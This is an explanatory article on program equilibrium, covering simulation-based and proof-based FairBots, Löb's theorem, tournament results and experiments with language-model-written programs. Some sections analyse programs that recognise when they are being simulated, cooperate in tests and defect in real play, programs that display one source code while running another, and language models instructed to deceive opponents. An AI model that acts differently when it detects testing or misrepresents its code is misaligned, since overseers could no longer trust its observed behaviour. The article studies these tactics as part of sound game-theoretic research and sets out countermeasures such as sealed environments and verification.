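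The harsher trust game also works because the players have different roles, with player 1 always looking at player 2, who never looks back. With the ε-grounded programs, the chance of reaching each further round falls by a constant proportion. Cooper and colleagues describe a game between a government and 99 citizens in which no such pattern can support democracy and honest taxpaying. To deter citizens who evade taxes only in very late rounds, the government must be more likely than they are to reach those rounds. To stop the government from becoming a dictatorship in somewhat earlier rounds, at least one citizen must be at least as likely as the government to reach them. A constant proportion can't meet both requirements. Their general limit doesn't rule out a less regular pattern, in which the government acts without simulating 80% of the time and the citizens usually look back exactly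 one round.

### Why no simulation saves the pirates

Even this freedom isn't enough for full cooperation among the pirates. The proof assigns each program a depth, which is the number of nested simulations when the program runs on a given random sequence. A program of depth 0 simulates nothing. A program can simulate only programs of smaller depth, because otherwise the chain of simulations would be longer than its own depth.

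A player can use this to hide a deviation. The new program runs the old one, measures its depth, and deviates only if the depth is at least some number t. An opponent can detect the deviation only when its own depth is at least t + 1.

In the pirates' game, let t be the largest number for which pirate 1's program has a depth of at least t with probability 3/4 or more. Pirate 1 now defects whenever the depth is at least t. This gets pirate 1 14 at least three quarters of the time, or 10.5 on average, so the others can't deter it by defecting and must use lawyers.

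Let p be pirate 1's probability of defecting and x the probability that pirate 2's program is deep enough to detect it. Even if pirate 3 hires a lawyer every time, deterrence requires

4p(1 − x) ≤ x, or x ≥ 4p/(4p + 1).

Since p is at least 3/4, x must also be at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program therefore has a depth of at least t + 1 with probability 3/4 or more.

Pirate 2 can then defect in the same way at depths of t + 1 and above. It is also among the first two in numerical order, so again only lawyers can deter it. By the same calculation, pirate 1's program must have a depth of at least t + 2 with probability 3/4 or more. But t was the largest number for which that was true, so no such equilibrium exists.

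Cooper and colleagues conclude that simulation-based programs can't attain Tennenholtz's folk theorem without shared randomness, though the proof excludes programs that punish a deviation by refusing to halt. Programs that compare texts can sustain cooperation in the pirate example. Each cooperates if all three texts match and otherwise hires a lawyer, so the other two always detect a change to one program, even if the changed program would have cooperated this time. Simulation-based programs ignore harmless differences in the text, but they can't guarantee that both of the others will detect a deviation.

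### What remains open for two players

With two players, the requirements on depth can become easier to meet at each step. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, if one player defects with probability p, the other must detect it with probability at least 2p/(3 + p). If p is 0.6, this minimum is 1/3. The detecting player could deviate at those same depths, so the first player must detect that deviation with probability at least 0.2, and the next minimum is 0.125. The requirements shrink towards zero, so programs can meet them and still halt. For the pirates, the requirements never shrank because a probability of 3/4 led to another 3/4.

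Cooper and colleagues prove that the obstacle disappears in this way for a large class of two-player outcomes. Let c₁ and c₂ be the strategies that the players hope to sustain. Both players must get strictly more than their minimax payoffs, and any other pair of strategies must leave at least one player strictly worse off. The same must hold for very small deviations. For every other pair s₁ and s₂, at least one player i must satisfy

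[uᵢ(s₁, c₂) − uᵢ(c₁, c₂)] + [uᵢ(c₁, s₂) − uᵢ(c₁, c₂)] < 0.

It is unknown whether simulationist programs that sustain c₁ and c₂ in equilibrium always exist under these conditions. Oesterheld still described the two-player case as unresolved when he spoke to Filan. The difficulty is that the proof assumes that players can observe each other's exact probabilities at every smaller depth, but a real program gets only sample actions. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that takes many independent samples from early rounds and one from each later round. They conjecture that it would sustain more equilibria than the ε-grounded programs.

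Players could also avoid the problem by creating shared random numbers themselves. Each player writes a string of random digits, called a seed, into their program. The programs combine the seeds digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If one player chooses a seed uniformly at random, the combined string is also uniformly random whatever the other player chooses, so neither player can gain by rigging a seed. The programs then use the combined string to generate a long shared sequence.

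A seed of fixed length can produce only a limited number of sequences, so the imagined game has a last possible round. A program that recognised this round could defect safely, because it couldn't be inside a simulation. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make the search require too much computation, and they note that the possible gain shrinks as the seeds get longer. The players would also have to agree on where in the code to put the seeds and how to combine them, which brings back some of the coordination that simulation was meant to avoid.

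## Opponents written in a different way

Simulation was meant to let players cooperate without first agreeing on the text of their programs. This requires a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is worded. Researchers call such programs robust, but they mostly use the word informally.

Oesterheld told Filan in 2026 that robustness is an intuitive property. His paper is titled "Robust program equilibrium", but the phrase doesn't name a solution concept, which is a precise test of what counts as a solution to a game, like Nash equilibrium. When he and his co-authors presented their later work at the AAAI conference, a game theorist told them it was strange to argue for robustness without building it into the solution concept. The objection has some force, because two CliqueBots pass the Nash test just as two FairBots do, so the test gives no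 reason to prefer FairBots.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) give a formal definition for one class of programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They call two programs behaviourally equivalent if one can prove that they choose the same action against every opponent. A program is "behavioural" if it treats any two equivalent opponents alike.

CliqueBot isn't behavioural, because it cooperates with itself but defects against a program that acts exactly as it does against everyone. That program stores the original CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with that text. A copy of CliqueBot with an extra space is not enough to show this, because it behaves differently from the original. The copy cooperates with its own text and defects against the original, while the original does the reverse. Filan said the same of a similar pair.

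The ε-grounded FairBot passes this test because it responds only to the opponent's probability of cooperating with it. But CooperateBot and DefectBot also pass, because they ignore their opponents. A useful program must also give its opponent a reason to cooperate.

Filan saw a similar problem in decision theory, where a test seems unfair if it punishes an agent for how it decides instead of what it chooses. Oesterheld agreed that rewards should depend on behaviour, but he thought this condition wasn't enough.

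### Four test opponents

The ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with a reformatted copy of itself. A rewrite that does the same job in a different way usually works too, but one innocent-looking change is risky:

```
run the opponent's program, with this program as its opponent
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    return whatever action it returned
```

Against any program that doesn't simulate, this rewrite cooperates exactly as often as the original FairBot. It also cooperates with the original FairBot, whose ε clause ends the chain of simulations. But two copies of the rewrite never halt, because each runs the other before reaching its own ε clause. Two players could each test the rewrite against the original FairBot, find that it works, and still end up with programs that never halt against each other.

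CliqueBot defects against every program whose source code differs from its own, so the FairBot does no better against it than against DefectBot. Ignoring the wording of the opponent's code doesn't help if the opponent's move depends on the wording of the FairBot's code.

The last test is a program whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network. The FairBot only has to run the network. If the network cooperates with the FairBot 99% of the time and ε = 0.05, the FairBot cooperates 99.05% of the time.

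### Cooperation by proof

The proof-based FairBot reasons about its opponent instead of running it. Barasz and colleagues credit the idea to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

```
if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The proofs use the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also describe programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot therefore earns 1 against it, compared with 1.20 against the ε-grounded FairBot.

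Two proof-based FairBots cooperate when they meet, although one might expect both proof searches to fail because each program seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

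The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. This is surprising because the first statement only asserts that a proof of P in the system would be correct, so one might expect the system to be able to prove it for every P, including false ones.

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, program 1 could use it to show that program 2 cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. Program 2 would cooperate for the same reason. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this implication, because the reasoning uses only the definitions of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both programs cooperate.

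The argument doesn't rely on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the two actions are just labels. If both programs searched for a proof of defection, and defected if they found one, they would defect on each other. Two ε-grounded FairBots would also defect on each other if the action in their ε clause were defection.

Barasz and colleagues show that two proof-based FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything provable in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument. *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that several separately proposed definitions of FairBot are equivalent, and *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* uses an equivalent definition to give a more elementary proof.

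The proof-based FairBot described above isn't quite a program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch's version searches only for proofs up to a certain length. He proved a form of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs and used it to show that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If the limits are too small for the programs to complete any proofs, both defect.

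### Why the two kinds of FairBot cooperate

Two players might both want a robust program but choose different kinds. Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility shows that they can still cooperate.

The easiest case is CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), a proof-based program by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. It searches for a proof of that implication and cooperates if it finds one. The proof is easy against the ε-grounded FairBot, because the FairBot either cooperates regardless of what CIMCIC does or copies CIMCIC's action. Both programs therefore cooperate.

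The proof-based FairBot must prove more, namely that the ε-grounded FairBot actually cooperates. The argument has five steps:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof-based FairBot cooperates, by definition.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, because it either does so without looking or copies its opponent.
3. Together, these mean that if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
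4. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.
5. The proof-based FairBot therefore cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does too.

According to Oesterheld, the two programs are compatible because playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy. The proof-based program never runs its opponent, so the ε-grounded FairBot runs at most one simulation in this match. None of the five steps requires ε to be positive, so even the plain copying program, which never halts against itself, would halt and cooperate here.

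The note also covers PrudentBot, a proof-based program that cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it would fail this check. Oesterheld therefore requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, or 0.95 when ε = 0.05. If θ were 0.99, PrudentBot would defect and the FairBot would cooperate only 5% of the time. (At exactly θ = 1 − ε, the note's proposition says that PrudentBot defects, but its proof and main theorem correctly have both programs cooperating.)

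The main theorem covers the ε-grounded FairBot, the proof-based FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. Any two of them cooperate and form an equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. With the usual payoffs, the upper limit on ε is again 1/3. CliqueBot isn't compatible with any of the four.

These results apply only to the two-player prisoner's dilemma, and for simplicity the note puts no limit on the length of proofs. The five steps also seem to work with Critch's bounded theorem, since step 3 has the form it requires.

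The proofs must also cover a program that acts at random. The program takes its random digits as an input, so there are only two cases, one where the digits trigger the ε clause and one where they don't. If the opponent cooperates, the FairBot cooperates in both cases, so the five-step argument doesn't need any probability calculations.

### Choosing between simulation and proof

The two kinds of FairBot cooperate with each other but respond differently to some other opponents:

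| Opponent | ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | Proof-based FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | Cooperates 5% of the time | Always defects |
| A program that cooperates 95% of the time | Defects 4.75% of the time | Always defects |
| A cooperative program too opaque for proofs | Cooperates | Defects |

The proof-based program defects in the second row because it can't prove that the opponent cooperates when the opponent sometimes doesn't.

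Proofs avoid the long chains of simulations that Filan called wasteful, but finding a proof can take far longer than reading one. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, far too many to try. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the bounded versions of their programs might need intractably long computations. A programmer could have the program try Löb's argument first, but this would help only against opponents to which it applies.

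Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but wonders which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Filan takes it less literally, as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other. It isn't clear whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that haven't been proved.

A player could also predict the opponent's behaviour from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can predict reciprocal cooperation between programs, including when the code is masked or obfuscated. They report that the models can reason about such code. A prediction could be quicker than a long chain of simulations, but a wrong one might lead a player to cooperate with a defector.

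Neither kind of FairBot requires the players to agree on wording, ε or proof limits, but the players must still agree on which outcome to aim for. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, but other games have several good outcomes that favour different players. Barasz and colleagues say that in such games the natural counterparts of their programs create a new coordination or bargaining problem and leave it unsolved. The ε-grounded programs have the same problem, because their programmers must choose a first move.

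### Opponents that never halt

If a program that doesn't halt defects by default, playing the FairBot against an endless program gives the same payoffs as playing it against DefectBot. The FairBot runs its opponent's program, so it never halts either unless its ε clause comes up first.

The players must not be able to threaten each other with programs that never halt. Suppose that both players get −1 if either program fails to halt. Player 1 could submit a program that runs player 2's program, defects if that program cooperates, and otherwise loops forever. Player 2's best reply is to submit CooperateBot. Player 1 then gets 5 and player 2 gets 0, which is less than the minimax payoff of 1.

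Cooper and colleagues exclude this kind of threat. They leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and compare only replies for which all the programs halt. For their general results on simulation, they also require the programs to keep halting if one player switches to any other program that halts on the same inputs. Player 1's program fails this requirement, because it halts against CooperateBot but not against DefectBot.

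They also give conditions under which an unfamiliar opponent can't keep their ε-grounded programs running forever. For example, the opponent may directly simulate the submitted programs only a finite number of times, and it must not make up the random numbers it passes to them. If it passed an endless list of 0.9s, a simulated program would wait forever for a number below ε.

A tournament organiser can't check whether every program will halt, so they have to set a time limit and decide which program is responsible when a match exceeds it. Under a rule that disqualifies any program that runs too long, a program that loops forever would usually get the FairBot disqualified as well. The organiser could instead count only each program's own steps towards its limit, excluding those of the programs it simulates, which would identify the program that is looping.

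### Time limits

The theory puts no limit on computing time, but any real limit will cut off some chains of calls. To keep the chance of a cutoff below one in a million, two FairBots must be allowed 270 calls per chain at ε = 0.05 and 1,375 at ε = 0.01. Proof searches can also run out of time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that any program with limited resources may fail to reach a conclusion about its opponent, whatever method it uses.

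Replaying unfinished matches with new random numbers might seem fair, but an opponent could exploit this rule. Suppose that a program loops forever 99% of the time and defects otherwise. When the FairBot simulates this program, the match will probably not finish. The matches that do finish are therefore mostly those in which the FairBot cooperated without looking. Among finished matches, the FairBot cooperates with probability

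0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 84%.

The opponent defects in all of them and earns 4.36 on average, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A fixed penalty for the program that overran would remove this advantage. Organisers could also announce the time limit in advance, so that players can choose ε accordingly.

### Programs that recognise a simulation

In the model, an opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. On a real computer, it might be able to by checking the clock or the chain of calls that started it. It might also save a file during the simulation and find it in the real game.

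An opponent that always recognised simulations could cooperate in them and defect in the real game. It would earn 5 and leave the FairBot's player with 0. Recognising only some simulations can be enough. Suppose that the opponent recognises a share s of them and always cooperates when it does. If it defects with probability d in the real game, the FairBot defects with probability

(1 − ε)(1 − s)d.

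This is the formula for a generous FairBot that forgives a share s of defections, so the same limit applies. At ε = 0.05, occasional defection becomes profitable once the opponent recognises more than about 30% of simulations, and constant defection once it recognises more than about 47%.

An opponent can easily detect some tests even without access to a clock. In *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, one program tests its opponent by running it against CooperateBot. A hostile opponent can cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against the program that ran the test. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by running the opponent against the FairBot itself.

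A tournament organiser can make it much harder for programs to tell whether they are being simulated by running the real game with the same procedure as the simulations. The programs also need a sealed environment with no clock, saved files, network connection or information about the calls above them in the call stack. This is harder to arrange for a program in everyday use, which may need a clock and a network connection.

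### Source code that isn't what runs

The most serious practical objection is that a player could show one program and run another. If player 2 displays the FairBot but runs DefectBot, player 1's FairBot simulates the displayed code and cooperates, so player 2 gets 5 and player 1 gets 0. CliqueBot and the proof-based FairBot can be fooled in the same way, because they also examine the displayed code. The model rules this out by assumption. Barasz and colleagues list the perfectly reliable exchange of source code first among the artificial features of their set-up.

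A tournament can enforce the assumption by collecting one file from each player, showing that file to the other programs, and running the same file. Outside a tournament, players need other evidence. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that publishes the source code it uses to decide on donations. Anyone who relies on this code needs a reason to believe that it really makes the decisions.

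The best reply to the objection is that both players have an incentive to provide such evidence. If neither can trust the other's code, they play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and earn 1 each. If both can, they earn 3 each, so verification is worthwhile as long as it costs each player less than 2. They could pay a third party to run both programs, or use smart contracts, where the published code is the code that runs.

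Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter faking. Suppose an inspector detects a fake before the game with probability c, and the honest player defects whenever a fake is detected. A player who displays the FairBot but runs DefectBot earns 5(1 − c) + c on average. This is no more than the 3 from honest cooperation if the inspector detects at least half of all fakes.

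## Programs that always cooperate, and what tournaments show

The ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so its player earns 3. A player who submitted DefectBot instead would earn 5, because CooperateBot cooperates with every program. Filan called this "pretty sad". Oesterheld replied that he wasn't sure how sad it was, and that it would be hard to fix.

Cooperating with programs that always cooperate looks like a fault if most opponents aren't strategic. Oesterheld's example was a rock with the word "cooperate" on it, which gives nobody a reason to cooperate in return. Some people also write programs that, like the rock, ignore what their opponents do. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in a typical tournament don't do anything useful, and said that entrants should mostly try to exploit them.

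Cooperating with CooperateBot looks less like a fault if the opponent's author understands program games. Such an author has little reason to submit CooperateBot unless other programs are likely to cooperate with it. Tit for tat also cooperates with constant cooperators, and people still consider it a reasonable strategy. But a player in an iterated game can defect once, perhaps in round 20, to see whether the opponent retaliates, and use the result in later rounds, which isn't possible in a game played once.

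### CooperateBot as a test

Oesterheld described to Filan how a strategic player might come to submit CooperateBot. The player chooses at random from the numbered copying programs described earlier. Copier 0 is CooperateBot, and each later copier treats its opponent the way that opponent treats the previous copier. Because the choice is random, the other player doesn't know in advance which copier to exploit.

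Oesterheld gave no probabilities, but a natural choice is to submit Copier k with probability ε(1 − ε)^k. Suppose that player 2 does this with ε = 0.05, and player 1 submits a program that defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with everything else:

| Player 2's program | Probability | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier 0 (CooperateBot) | 5% | Defect | Cooperate | 5 |
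| Copier 1 | 4.75% | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Copier 2 or higher | 90.25% | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |

Copier 1 runs player 1's program against CooperateBot, sees it defect, and defects in response. Compared with cooperating every time, player 1 gains 2 with probability ε and loses 3 with probability ε(1 − ε). The net change is

2ε − 3ε(1 − ε) = −ε(1 − 3ε),

which is negative when ε is below 1/3. At ε = 0.05, player 1 expects 2.9575 instead of 3.

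This is the same limit as for two FairBots, because the list is another way to play tit for tat. Copier k does what tit for tat would do in round k + 1, and player 1's action against Copier k is the opponent's move in that round. If both players choose from the list in this way, with ε at most 1/3, they always cooperate and are in equilibrium. None of the programs acts at random, since each player's only random choice is which program to pick before the game starts.

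However, the list protects CooperateBot only weakly. At ε = 0.05, defecting against CooperateBot gains 2 when the opponent is a naive player who always submits it, and loses only 0.0425 on average when the opponent uses the list. Defecting is therefore better on average if there is more than one naive player for every 47 who use the list. Even at ε = 1/6, where the deterrent is strongest, one for every 24 is enough.

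Cooperating with CooperateBot makes more sense if many programs directly test how their opponents treat it and cooperate only with those that don't exploit it. An otherwise cooperative program that exploits CooperateBot loses 3 points against each of these programs. Its loss against two of them is greater than its gain from exploiting two CooperateBots.

Oesterheld suggested that the right response to CooperateBot depends on who wrote it. If the author has published on program equilibrium, a player should suspect that some program is running tests. If the author spent ten minutes on it, the program is more likely to be a mistake.

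### Would defection be safe?

The simplest fix is to add a line at the start of FairBot that makes it defect if the opponent's text is CooperateBot's. Two programs with this line still cooperate with each other. A player can no longer switch to CooperateBot without lowering their payoff, because they would then earn 0.

But this check also depends on a program's exact text, so it would miss a CooperateBot that counts to ten before cooperating. The FairBot could instead look for programs that never read their opponent's code, but a program can read the code and ignore it. Oesterheld thought anyone who wanted to win a tournament should collect many such checks, though he found them unsatisfying as a general solution.

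Filan considered a broader check, in which the program plays the FairBot's strategy if the opponent seems strategically designed and defects otherwise. Two authors might write this check differently, and one program might then misclassify the other as a rock. The extra code would also make the program harder for proof-based opponents to analyse.

PrudentBot tests behaviour instead, and defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot. It needs a slightly stronger proof system than the proof-based FairBot does. To show that the FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that the FairBot won't find a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't rule this out, because it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

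Simulating this test causes a different problem. Suppose that the FairBot, whenever its ε clause doesn't come up, first runs its opponent against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperates, the FairBot defects, and otherwise it continues as usual. Two of these programs will sometimes fail each other's test, because each cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. At ε = 0.05, each call has a 5% chance of ending the chain with cooperation and a 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% chance of ending it with defection. The programs therefore cooperate only

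0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475) = 51.3%

of the time. Lowering ε doesn't help, because both chances shrink together. Running the test twice, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot both times, raises the figure to 95.5%.

A player considering defection needs to know whether the opponent would still cooperate with the player's own program, but even a perfect version of this test would only show whether the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. A proof-based program could instead look for a proof that "if this program defects, the opponent cooperates", and defect if it found one. It would find one for CooperateBot. Against a copy of itself, it should fail to find one, since both copies take the same action. But the copies may not be able to prove that this search fails, again because the proof system can't establish its own consistency, and they need that proof to predict each other.

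The question is even harder to answer by simulation. Running the opponent against DefectBot replaces the player's program with a different one, and running it against the player's real program leaves out the hypothetical defection. Filan considered changing the program's answer in the computer's memory during the simulation, but doubted that this was the right approach.

Oesterheld suggested that the question would be clearer in a game where programs could run each other but not read each other's code. A player could then run the opponent's program and answer "defect" whenever that program called the player's own. CooperateBot would cooperate without making such a call, while a FairBot would usually make the call, receive "defect", and defect.

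### One round with visible source code

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran the LessWrong tournament for which a forum member had proposed MimicBot, the early version of the ε-grounded FairBot. Each entrant submitted a function in the programming language Scheme, and each program played one round against every other program after receiving its opponent's source code. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a program failed to answer within ten seconds, it received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector.

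There were 21 entries. If they had all cooperated, each would have scored 40, and if they had all defected, each would have scored 20. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the average was about 29 and the winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39. A commenter later ran the tournament another 100 times to reduce the effect of luck:

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
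|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | MimicBot with an extra check, which always defected in practice | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | MimicBot with a trap for programs that changed their length | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal probability | 36 | 32.48 |
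| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal probability | 38 | 32.03 |
| HonoreDB | Tested its opponent against a DefectBot, then played MimicBot | 23 | 26.43 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |

The top three programs in the original tournament ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Many opponents simulated them, but a random program can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Sy was also lucky that her program cooperated only once in 20 games, against selbram's program, which defected. A program that cooperates 20% of the time has only about a 7% chance of cooperating at most once in 20 games.

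This success depended on the other entries, few of which punished defection reliably. Several entrants didn't know Scheme well, and at least two of the more ambitious programs had bugs. Against a FairBot with ε = 0.05, Sy's program would average 1.28, whereas cooperating would earn 2.

The entries closest to the ε-grounded FairBot had mixed results. selbram's program copied its opponent only if the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. selbram expected to meet many other MimicBots, but no opponent passed this check, so the program behaved like DefectBot. HonoreDB's program ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot before playing MimicBot, much like the repeated test described above. HonoreDB had hurriedly removed parts of the program because of bugs. An entry called "Mimic--", whose name suggests a similar design, averaged 29.62.

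Entrants in the tournament also had reasons both to exploit CooperateBot and to spare it. Two of the entrants who submitted CooperateBots said they did so deliberately. One expected the other programs to cooperate with CooperateBot but thought they might not cooperate with each other. The other had simulated a tournament of the strategies under discussion and found that CooperateBot did fairly well. Many of those strategies tested whether their opponents cooperated with CooperateBot.

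Quinn's program, which had the highest average in the reruns, took advantage of the same tests. It cooperated with CooperateBot to trick the programs that ran these tests into cooperating, and defected against everyone else. Cooperating with the three CooperateBots lost it 3 points in total, while each opponent that cooperated by mistake added 2. Its average implies that about seven of the other 17 opponents cooperated with it. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so any program that simulated it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1.

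Another entrant, nshepperd, feared failing such tests and removed a clause that exploited CooperateBot. After seeing three CooperateBots in the results, nshepperd thought removing it had probably been a mistake.

### Simulating the rounds to come

In a later LessWrong tournament, in 2014, the bots played matches of 100 rounds and could simulate each other. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two bots that always cooperated scored 300 each. Everyone knew the number of rounds, which normally gives players a reason to defect at the end. Against tit for tat, a bot that cooperated for 99 rounds and then defected would score 302.

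Simulation let bots punish this defection before it happened. One participant described a bot that cooperates until someone defects, but in round 98 also simulates the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100. If the opponent would defect in either round, the bot defects in all three remaining rounds. The opponent can then score at most 97 × 3 + 3 = 294, so cooperation can last to the end. Because the number of rounds is known, the bot can skip simulation in the last two, and the simulations stop without an ε clause.

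At least eleven bots took part. Successful entries used a similar idea. They simulated each opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. These bots cooperated with each other and defected against opponents that didn't respond.

The tournament had elimination rounds, so harming a rival could help a player more than scoring points. CheeseBot had the highest average in the first round, but TatForTit defected against it in the third-last round of their match. According to CheeseBot's author, TatForTit lost 2 points by doing this and CheeseBot lost 5. In the program game, where players want a high score and don't care about their rank, this defection would be a mistake.

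The prediction-market site Manifold ran another iterated tournament, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* Entrants wrote JavaScript programs that received the opponent's code and the history of their match. Every program played every other program and itself, in matches of 1 to 100 games. The payoffs were again 3, 2, 1 and 0, averaged over the games in each match.

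Entrants submitted 62 programs, but only 42 survived the organiser's checks. Most of those that dropped out once the tournament had started had errors in their code. One lost its place for simulating another entry. If all 42 had cooperated, each would have scored 84:

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator (winner) | 85 |
| Benjamin Cosman's list of fixed responses (second) | 80 |
| Tit for tat (tenth) | 66 |
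| Average of all programs | 59.5 |
| DefectBot | 57 |
| CooperateBot (last) | 42 |

The winning program used simulation to test whether it could defect without losing its opponent's cooperation. It first simulated the opponent's next move, then added two defections of its own to a copy of the match history and simulated the opponent's replies. If the opponent would cooperate now and defect after each of those defections, the program played tit for tat; otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with tit for tat and grim trigger but exploited CooperateBot.

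This was easy to test here because the programs responded to a history, which the winner could alter without changing its own code. In the one-shot game, the opponent can respond only to the code. The winning program also didn't need an ε clause, because in its simulations it gave the opponent the code of a simple tit for tat program instead of its own. This prevented two simulators from simulating each other forever. It ran the opponent with its own routine because some entries could detect the one the organiser supplied.

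Four other entries cooperated with the winner because of its identification number. At least one entrant used such programs to improve the chances of a bot they could bet on. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without the extra points from such programs. Filan, who came third, told Oesterheld he had realised too late that the best plan was to submit three programs, two of which cooperated only with the other, and bet on that one.

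### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write programs for these games as well as read them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write Python programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each program could read its opponent's current code during the match. After each match, each model saw the results and its opponent's program, then wrote a new program. Each pair did this ten times, and the researchers ran the whole experiment ten times.

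The first programs made the most use of the opponent's code. Later programs analysed it much less, relied on the history of moves, and were simpler. The models mostly settled on variants of tit for tat, but they still adapted to each other between matches. Only about 10% of later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program.

The researchers gave some models cooperative aims and told others to deceive their opponents when it helped. They then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. A population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

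In the prediction test mentioned earlier, models had to predict whether each of 239 existing programs would cooperate with CooperateBot for ten rounds. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names. The models made more mistakes with programs that made random choices, including the ε-grounded FairBot, even though it is certain to cooperate with CooperateBot.

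Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked copies of DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on any text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated on 85.5% of their moves. Two CliqueBots written separately would probably have defected every time. But the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the code analysis was inconclusive, so similarity may not explain all the cooperation. In both experiments, the programs could see their opponent's earlier moves, so they could play tit for tat without simulating anything.
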